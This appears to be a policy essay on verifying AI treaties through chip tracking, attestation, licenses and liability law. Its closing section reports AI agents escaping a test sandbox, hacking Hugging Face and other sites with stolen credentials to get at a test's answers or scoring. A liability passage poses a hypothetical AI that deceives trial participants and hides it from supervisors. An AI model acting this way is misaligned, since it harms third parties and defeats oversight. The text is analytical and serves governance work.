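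Of the IAEA's methods, comparing independent sources carries over best to data centres. The agency checks a state's declarations against its inspectors' findings, and both against public material and information from other states. An AI inspectorate could compare chip lists, site visits, factory records and tips from insiders in the same way, so a host that lied would have to make all of them agree.

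### What states could verify now

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the main methods would take to develop. They assumed strong political support and an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating.

| Method | Estimated lead time | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips, owners and sites | Under 1 year | High |
| Inspect data centers, count chips and install cameras | Under 1 year | High |
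| Inspect chip factories | Under 1 year | High |
| Limit communication between groups of chips | Under 1 year | High |
| Recognize permitted work by its power and network patterns | Under 2 years | High |
| Track every chip from factory to data center | 1–3 years | Medium |
| Rerun samples on trusted hardware | 1–5 years | Medium |
| Attach secure monitoring processors to chips | 2–5 years | Medium |

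The estimates date from November 2024, but they are for development time, so the two years since have shortened the wait only where someone has done the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the study and campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, still considers the simplest methods ready. According to its *Summary*, inspectors could begin visiting data centers and counting chips almost immediately.

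Limiting communication between chips is the most useful of the quick methods for stopping large training runs. Inspectors divide a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips can still run models that answer text questions, because this needs little communication between groups, but they can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors can check the cables and switches without seeing any code. However, the limits may block permitted work with images and video, and they will fail if developers learn to train large models over slow connections.

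*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines whether states could verify different kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
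| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate the work done in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They made four pessimistic assumptions to avoid promising too much:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors will have to watch small sites too.
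- Better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

Harack and colleagues judged that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data centres, while Scher and Thiergart thought many agreements were feasible even at short notice. They differ mainly in how much access they assume inspectors will get. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can do without advanced equipment if the host lets them read its code. Harack and colleagues plan for a host that will never allow this, because the code may belong to its army. A treaty limited to commercial data centres could start much sooner than one that includes military sites, but a state could then move forbidden work to a military site.

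The equipment that would protect a host's secrets will take the longest to prepare. Harack and colleagues believe that engineers could design, build and install recording devices outside the chips in as little as several months of concentrated work. They expect new security features inside the chips to take several years, because manufacturers must first design them and then replace much of the existing stock of chips. They also want states to build a neutral data centre for the reruns, and both sides would have to inspect and guard it. If governments don't start until there is a crisis, they will be able to count each other's chips and switch them off, but to keep the chips running they will have to show their rivals the code.

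## Building controls into shared hardware

A chip could send inspectors a signed message about the hardware and software at a site. Inspectors would then have less need to read the code, so the chip's owner could reveal less to them. Engineers can also design chips that stop working outside agreed limits, which reduces what a deployer gains from a breach.

Some of these controls need only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. A manufacturer can write new firmware for chips it has already sold, but the owner has to install it. Controls that need new circuits can only go into chips the manufacturer hasn't made yet.

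| Control | Exists today | What new firmware could add | What needs a new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove identity and settings | Nvidia's H100 and later data-center chips can sign a report about themselves | Signed records of how much work the chip has done | Protection for the signing key against an owner with a laboratory |
| Show rough location | Researchers have tested it on H100s, and Nvidia offers a tracking tool | Regular checks that the owner can't easily turn off | The same protection for the key |
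| Limit which other chips it joins | Operators can do this with cables and switches | A list of permitted partners, which a skilled owner might remove | Speed limits in the connection circuits |
| Stop unless someone renews its license | Some manufacturers sell processor features that a license unlocks | A license check on chips like the H100 | Circuits that stop the chip even if the owner replaces its firmware |

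### Proving identity and settings

The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. In a process called attestation, an inspector checks a chip by sending it a random number. The chip combines that number with a hash of its firmware and settings into a report, which it signs with its private key. Anyone with the certificate can confirm that this chip signed the report and that nobody altered it. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report.

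Attestation could help enforce the hacking rule. Trusted software on the server could hash the model as it loads and put the hash in the signed report. An inspector could then check, daily if necessary, that this hash matches the one the company deposited before deployment, without seeing the model's parameters. The report could also confirm that the approved monitoring program is running, but not whether the deployer sends all of the model's activity through it.

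The signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they recorded the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory and used it to recover keys that sign attestations. The attack worked on Intel and AMD processors. It also undermined the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on those processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the party under inspection in an international agreement always has.

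### Timing a reply

The same signature can show roughly where a chip is. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains the method. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a request, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the round trip. Satellite positioning wouldn't work, because its signals are too weak inside a data center and are easy to fake.

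Signals in optical fiber cover about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If a signed reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. In general,

distance ≤ 100 km × delay in milliseconds.

Suppose the owner has permission to use a chip in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out mainland China. The owner can't cheat by answering from a computer near the landmark, because only the chip holds the key needed to sign the reply, and fetching a signature from China would also take at least 19 milliseconds.

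Delay can't give an exact position because many things besides distance slow a reply. Cables take indirect routes, network equipment adds delay, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. A chip 300 km away may well take 10 milliseconds to answer. The owner can also add delay on purpose. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected building in Malaysia, so it doesn't prove that the owner did anything wrong. Inspectors can repeat the request many times and use the fastest reply, since these delays only make a chip look farther away than it is.

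More landmarks narrow the area. If two landmarks 1,400 km apart get replies within 10 and 6 milliseconds, the chip lies within 1,000 km of the first and 600 km of the second. The area that meets both conditions is 200 km wide and about 740 km long, small enough to tell some countries apart but too large to find a building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That accuracy requires a reply within a third of a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be in or near the same city as the chip.

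The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule China out. A careful inspector would require an even faster reply, because a state that wanted to cheat could build a chain of radio towers, and radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply limits the distance to 1,500 km. The Singapore landmark would still rule out Hainan, but the Hanoi landmark would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China.

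The method is cheap. IAPS estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months, and that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A trial on H100s used ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests the network could cost less.

Companies already use similar checks. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence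 Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That coverage is equivalent to about 0.5% of the number of frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide.

A smuggler can also leave the chip disconnected, so a regime needs a rule for chips that go offline. If 1% of honest owners' chips are offline for repairs at any time, a fleet of 100,000 has about 1,000 offline chips, and a few hundred stolen ones could go unnoticed among them. The rule could give the owner 14 days to bring an offline chip back online or show it to an inspector.

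### Smaller groups and licenses that expire

Location tells inspectors little about what a chip is doing. Two other controls limit the work itself.

One hardware control restricts a chip's fast connections to a fixed group of chips. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described this in 2024 as a way to sell powerful chips to foreign customers without letting them combine the chips into a supercomputer. Inspectors could impose the same limit with cables and switches, for example on groups of 128 chips, but this control builds it into the chip.

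The slow link between groups hampers training because the groups have to keep combining their updates to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full exchange at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes. Sending that takes 40 seconds at 400 gigabits a second, a common speed inside data centers, but about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second. By contrast, sending a thousand text answers of 10 kilobytes each over the slower link would take less than a tenth of a second. Developers can reduce the limit's effect on training by compressing the exchanges or doing them less often.

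The other control is a license that expires. Also in 2024, the computer security researcher James Petrie published a design in which a regulator signs a message that names the chip and limits how much work it may do. The chip counts its work and stops when it reaches that limit. The owner can load the next license by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 already had the necessary security features, and that a firmware update could add licensing within a year. An owner with the right equipment could still attack the hardware.

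The license period has to be shorter than the job it is meant to prevent. The table is based on the chip speed from the earlier examples and the assumption that the chips can work together efficiently.

| Chips working together | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 128 | 62 years |
| 30,000 | 96 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1 million | 3 days |

A state with 100,000 chips could renew a 30-day license, begin a forbidden run the same day and finish before any chip stopped. With a million chips, even a weekly license would be too long. The two controls work better together because the connection limit slows the run enough that the license expires before the run finishes.

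In the two-firm example, a firm gains 4 from a year-long breach. Suppose the chance of discovery, p, is 0.25, and discovery comes early enough to stop the firm's chips after a month. The firm then gains only a third of a unit if discovered and the full 4 if not, so its average gain falls to about 3.1 and the penalty L needed to deter it falls from 16 to about 12.3. The improvement is modest because withholding a license depends on someone noticing the breach, whereas a connection limit works even if nobody does.

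### Control that no single state holds

If the United States alone issued the licenses, it could switch off China's chips and exempt its own. China would not accept that, and American allies might not either. Each chip could instead be programmed to accept only licenses signed by several states.

If n states each hold a key and a chip's license needs k signatures, any k of them can unlock the chip. Keeping it locked requires at least n − k + 1 of them to refuse.

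| Signatures required | States needed to free a chip | States needed to stop one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

If only two states hold keys, requiring one signature lets each free its own chips, and requiring both lets each shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. Preventing both requires at least three independent key-holders. If two of the three are close allies, they control everyone's chips. The United States and China would need a third party that neither controls, and finding one may be harder than designing the chip.

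The best-developed proposals for jointly controlled chips are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues set out in a series of 2025 papers. A small "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip, monitors the data going in and out, and checks the chip's work against a set of rules. A sealed enclosure surrounds both and is meant to disable them if someone tries to break in. The design would be open source so that each state's engineers could look for hidden functions.

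The parties can change the rules without replacing the chips. A rule might cap the operations in a training run, or let a large group of chips run only models that have passed agreed tests. In one kind of agreement, the device only produces evidence of compliance, and states decide how to respond. In another, it enforces rules that the agreed number of parties have signed. States will find the evidence-only version easier to accept because it can't stop their chips, but it leaves them to punish breaches after they happen.

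Flexible rules need a default for when the parties fall out and the current license expires without enough signatures for a new one. If the chips stop working, a diplomatic quarrel could shut down hospitals and banks that depend on AI. Letting the chips run freely would allow a state to escape the limits by causing a quarrel. A sensible default would keep chips working in small groups on models that have already passed the tests, and block large training runs until the parties agree again.

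If the parties deadlocked, nobody could lower a cap on training compute as the compute needed for a given ability fell. The parties could write a falling cap into the original rules, so that they don't need a new agreement every year to keep up with progress.

### Keys and tampering

Joint control of licenses doesn't work if one company can replace the firmware that checks them. Today Nvidia alone signs firmware for its chips, and the American government could pressure it. The chips would therefore have to reject any firmware that lacks the same set of signatures a license requires. Hackers can also steal a company's keys. In 2022, they stole two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software for Windows, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. Those certificates didn't control the firmware inside AI chips, but much stronger attackers would try to steal a key that did.

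Spreading keys among several states protects against both theft and loss. Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year and a separate 2% chance of being permanently lost, independent of the other keys. If a license requires both of two keys, there is a 0.04% chance that thieves could forge one and a 4% chance that nobody could ever issue another. If it requires any two of three keys, both chances are about 0.12%. The parties would also need a procedure for replacing a lost key before another was lost.

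A state that can't forge a license may try to bypass the chip's license check. The threat depends mostly on whether the state has to repeat the attack on each chip. If a technician needs a day to unlock each chip, unlocking 30,000 takes 120 people about a year, which a large state could pay for but might struggle to keep secret. If the technicians find a flaw in the firmware, they can unlock every chip in the country within hours. Each chip should therefore have its own key, and the program that checks licenses should be small enough for outsiders to examine line by line.

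In February 2021, Nvidia released a graphics card that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that gamers could buy it. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. The mining company NiceHash completely defeated a later version in 2022. The limit protected a sales strategy, so Nvidia presumably spent less on it than a treaty would justify. But the attackers were hobbyists and miners, and a state has far greater resources.

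Inspections help against attacks that damage the hardware. If a state has opened 30,000 of its million chips (3%), inspectors who examine 100 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided that they can recognize the tampering. Inspectors would find nothing wrong with chips that had only a firmware flaw, so a regime also needs independent laboratories that keep attacking the regime's chips and a fast way to repair the flaws they find.

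Controls can also fail by accident. If the license check wrongly stops one chip in 10,000 each day, a run on 30,000 chips will be interrupted about three times a day. A faulty update could do much more harm. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Updates for AI chips should go to a small share of them first, and a chip that can't complete its check should get a grace period of a few days before it stops. Cheaters could use the grace period too, so it has to count toward the license period.

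### The Chip Security Act

The closest any of this has come to law is a bill in the US Congress against chip smuggling. As introduced in May 2025, the *Chip Security Act* (Bill Huizenga's office, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip for export. By July, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025) also accepted audits and company certifications. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, as Huizenga's office announced in *UNANIMOUS*.

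Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the bill in the House, offered a detailed version in June as an addition to the annual defense bill. Under the text in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would study the options, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. Exported chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country. Four kinds would qualify:

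- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements by a reliable company, normally an American one, that it can account for all the chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- any other method that the department considers good enough

The company statements, which the text calls "attestations", are promises made by people, not signatures made by chips. The department could choose different mechanisms for different countries and buyers. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require reports when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip. A breach would count as a violation of export-control law. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

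The bill also has important limits. It does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or anything that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area. The department may require stronger mechanisms later, but only after an assessment due within two years, and it could then take up to two more years to impose them. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States.

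The bill would therefore put location checks into use, but not connection limits or expiring licenses. China would learn nothing from it about American data centers. Its main value for an international agreement would be practical experience with running checks on many chips.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the March version for asking only for "periodic" inspections, which gives a company time to move its chips before an auditor arrives. Rehman, who admits having no legal experience, also thinks the deadlines are too long at the current pace of AI. The point about inspections is sound, and the June text has the same weakness. The Commerce Department could fix it by requiring unannounced audits in its final rule.

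The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the measures needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the act, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the defense bill's text on December 8, that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week.

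### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, but that their reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview in which Foster told this to MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

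Foster supports the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts agreed with him, telling Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available. The trial on H100s and Alphabet's tracking also suggest this. Nvidia's decision in November to require its tracking tool is strong evidence that basic tracking is feasible. The bill also accepts a site audit, which needs no new technology.

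The association's claim would be better supported if it referred to tracking that can defeat a determined state. Nobody has shown that a timing check works against an attacker who can open thousands of chips and extract their keys. A weaker check may be enough to catch smugglers, who mostly want to resell chips quickly, but an agreement between rival states needs one that can withstand that kind of attack.

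### New weaknesses and foreign trust

Security engineers have reason to dislike any function that lets an outsider query or stop a chip, because an attacker may learn to use it too. The US government's Clipper chip, proposed in 1993, is a cautionary example. It would have encrypted telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while defeating the investigators' access, and the project soon collapsed. Splitting the key did little to reassure foreign customers, because the same government held both halves.

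Foreign buyers may react similarly to AI chip controls. Transformer reported that Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the first tracking proposals, and that Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. If customers come to see American chips as surveillance tools, some will buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei, whose chips would fall outside the controls.

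Supporters reply that a timing check needs neither a kill switch nor access to the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also argues that tracking would help American exports by letting officials approve more sales. Without tracking, it says, officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which drive buyers to Chinese alternatives, and generous approvals, which let smugglers divert chips. The June text supports this argument with a provision for the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

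Supporters have the better case on timing checks. A landmark can measure how far away a chip might be but not what the chip is doing, though the government's record of locations and users would still bother some customers. That defense doesn't apply to licenses, because a license that someone can refuse to renew is a kill switch, whatever its designers call it. Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced chips. If only the US government issued them, foreign buyers would have good reason to worry. Joint control and an open design would address much of that concern, but Congress is not considering either.

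### What hardware controls leave open

Millions of powerful chips are already in use without these controls. New firmware can add them to many of these chips, but an owner who plans a breach won't install it. Manufacturers could make updates a condition of repairs and future sales, which would work best on companies that need both. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and all new chips carry the controls, the old chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. But 1% of the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

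Some states will also make chips outside the scheme. In 2025, Transformer described Chinese efforts to triple the country's output of AI chips within a year, though it judged Chinese chips far behind American ones in quality and scale. An agreement on hardware therefore has to include China's chip designers and factories. An agreement that covered only American chips would also give China another reason to replace them.

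Location checks also don't identify who is using a chip. A company in a forbidden country can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every timed reply will still be correct. The defense bill would separately require a license for remote access.

The hardest cases involve permitted chips doing work that looks safe. A deployer can disguise training as ordinary use, or split a forbidden job into pieces that each stay below the limit. A guarantee processor could catch some of this by adding up the pieces, if the parties have written a rule that defines them, but it can't determine what an output will be used for. An approved model can write security tests for a hospital and also help someone break into one, using the same chips, software and monitoring program. The signed reports will be accurate even if the monitor misses an attack that damages a hospital.

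## Making deployers pay for harm

A hospital that suffers such an attack can sue the deployer for its losses. Tort law, which decides who must compensate whom for an injury, applies only after the damage is done, but a deployer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose better monitoring costs a deployer $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 5% to 1%. The monitoring prevents an average of $20 million of harm a year. If strangers bear that harm, the deployer loses $10 million a year by installing the monitoring. If the deployer has to compensate them in full, it gains an average of $10 million a year. But a deployer that expects victims to win in court less than half the time won't install the monitoring.

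Liability doesn't depend on anyone writing a rule about monitoring. The deployer decides which safeguards are worth buying, and it knows its systems better than a regulator does. For this reason Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main instrument of AI governance. He was responding to three researchers who think it should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. One of them, Ramakrishnan, writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that he expects tort law to be the main form of AI governance until then.

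### What a claimant must prove

Every claimant has to prove harm and show that the defendant caused it. What else they must prove depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What else the claimant must prove | If every competitor did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care | Helps the company, but does not settle the case |
| Product liability for a bad design | The product was defective, which in many American states means that a safer design was feasible | Helps if nobody knew of a safer design |
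| Strict liability | The activity is one that the law treats as abnormally dangerous | Does not excuse the company, though very common activities usually fall outside the category |

An American tugboat case shows that following common practice does not always protect a company from liability. In 1928, two tugs without working radios lost two coal barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 the appeals court held the tugs' owner liable because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

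In practice, industry custom still influences judges and juries, and competition can make it laxer. If both firms in the two-firm example drop their limits, having no limits becomes the custom. Negligence law also requires only the precautions a reasonable company would know about. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a developer could take every established precaution, cause a disaster and owe nothing.

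Strict liability closes that gap. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible pays for injuries however careful they were. AI companies then have a reason to look for new precautions as well as adopt known ones. But careful companies pay too, which may discourage useful work. Geistfeld's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* adds that people would pay for duplicate insurance, which could leave them worse off if the gain in safety is small. This objection is serious for everyday accidents, which people's own insurance often covers, but weaker for catastrophes, which ordinary policies don't cover well.

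American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Claimants often plead several legal theories at once, as Florida's attorney general did in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

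### Four choices in writing the rule

A legislature has to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. A hospital's system may involve the developer of the model, a software company that built a product on it, and the hospital. Nuclear law places all liability on the plant operator. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similarly making frontier model developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a cap. This makes lawsuits simpler and insurance easier to buy, but a customer who owes nothing has little reason to leave the developer's monitoring switched on. I think it is better to let victims claim the full amount from any company that contributed, and let the companies divide the cost according to their share of the blame.

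Weil objects to the cap because it shifts the largest losses to the public. The proposal's answer is that bankruptcy would limit what a company pays anyway. That is a fair reply if the cap is close to what the company could pay, but a much lower cap would weaken deterrence.

The burden of proof matters because the company holds the logs. Courts can order the company to hand them over, and can presume it caused the harm if it doesn't.

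The legislature also has to decide how following an official standard affects a company's liability. Making compliance a complete defense would be dangerous when companies write their own safety frameworks, as they do under the American state laws. It would also remove any reason for a company to act on a danger that the standard overlooks. A better rule would treat a breach of the standard as proof of negligence, and compliance as evidence of care that a victim can rebut.

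Finally, contracts can move the loss to someone else. OpenAI's consumer terms have limited what it owes a user to $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. Such terms don't bind a stranger like Hugging Face, but a developer can require a business customer to reimburse it for strangers' claims. This is reasonable if the customer controls the risk and can pay. If a small firm takes on a billion-dollar risk it can't control, the agreement only removes the developer's reason to be careful.

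### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

A firm in the two-firm example gains 4 by breaking the rule alone. If it can pay at most 12, damages deter it only when 12 × p > 4, so p must exceed one third. This threshold is the same whether the harm is 12 or 12,000, because the firm loses 12 either way.

A probability of one third is hard to reach through lawsuits, because somebody has to suffer harm, trace it to the firm and win. If a breach causes harm half the time and victims then win half their cases, p, the chance that a breach leads to a successful lawsuit, is 0.25. A presumption in the victims' favor that raised their success rate to 80% would lift p to 0.4, which is above one third. But if a breach causes a disaster only one time in 50, p can't exceed 0.02 even if victims win every case.

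This is the judgment-proof problem, and it also distorts firms' choice of safeguards. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 of harm, and a safeguard costing 0.5 would lower its chance from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would prevent 10 of harm on average but save the firm only 0.12, so the firm won't buy it.

Some companies can pay much larger damages than others before becoming judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests asking whether a frontier company could pay about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could cover. Google's parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and could pay that amount alone, while many younger companies could not. A rich company can also limit what it would have to pay by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts can pursue the parent.

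Nobody could pay for the worst cases. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so the damages would exceed $10 trillion. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

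In another approach, the Florida Attorney General's suit seeks to hold Altman personally liable for harm from ChatGPT. An executive's fortune would not cover a catastrophe either, but the prospect of losing it may influence someone who could otherwise keep it if the company went bankrupt.

### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

Because a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, Weil would make it pay after a near miss. If its AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the system risked.

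His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The average cost of that risk is

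0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

When victims' injuries differ, Weil would divide the money by a formula given in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

S is one victim's punitive damages, and N is the average cost of the catastrophic risk, here $2 billion. C_P is that victim's compensation and C_T is the expected total for all victims, so C_P/C_T is 1/100 in the example. E_P measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, E_P is 1, and if they reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries. The ratio E_P/E_A gives a company more reason to prevent the injuries most closely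 connected to catastrophe.

The example assumes that a near miss was certain. If the system had only a 10% chance of revealing its danger through a smaller accident, the company could expect to pay a tenth of the $2 billion. To raise that expected payment to the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion after the accident, which the company might not have. The formula would allow that correction because it is based on expected harm, but Weil suggests estimating the expected total from the harm the system actually did.

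American law puts large obstacles in the way, and Weil acknowledges the first two:

- Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few claimants could prove.
- The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In the clinical trial, nine times is $90 million, or 4.5% of what Weil's method requires.
- In 2007, the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil would charge for harm to outsiders that never occurred.

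State courts or legislatures could relax the requirement of malice, but they can't change the constitutional limits. A legislature might do better to create a separate charge, payable to the state, for dangerous near misses. The charge would be much more like a regulatory fine.

The estimate of the risk is also uncertain. METR's reviewers, who had a private version of Anthropic's risk report, were not confident that they would detect a higher risk, and a jury would have to choose between each side's hired experts. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that suitable near misses may be hard to find and that the awards would be too noisy a signal to make companies more careful. It recommends instead a government program that charges companies for the risk in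 advance. Weil accepts that his method fails if a catastrophe comes without a warning.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a warning of this kind. OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack when they lacked the safeguards it puts on released models. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment to the internet. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

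Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

The known damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. Ordinary compensation to Hugging Face would therefore hardly affect OpenAI's decisions.

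On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

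The other targets included the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

The state makes two claims, and neither requires it to prove that a particular person lost money. To prove a public nuisance, it must show that OpenAI interfered substantially and unreasonably with a right that the public shares. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company is a private wrong, and the state can point to the other incidents and the risk to every computer connected to the internet. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. For this claim, it relies on OpenAI's assurances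 that it tested its models under strict control.

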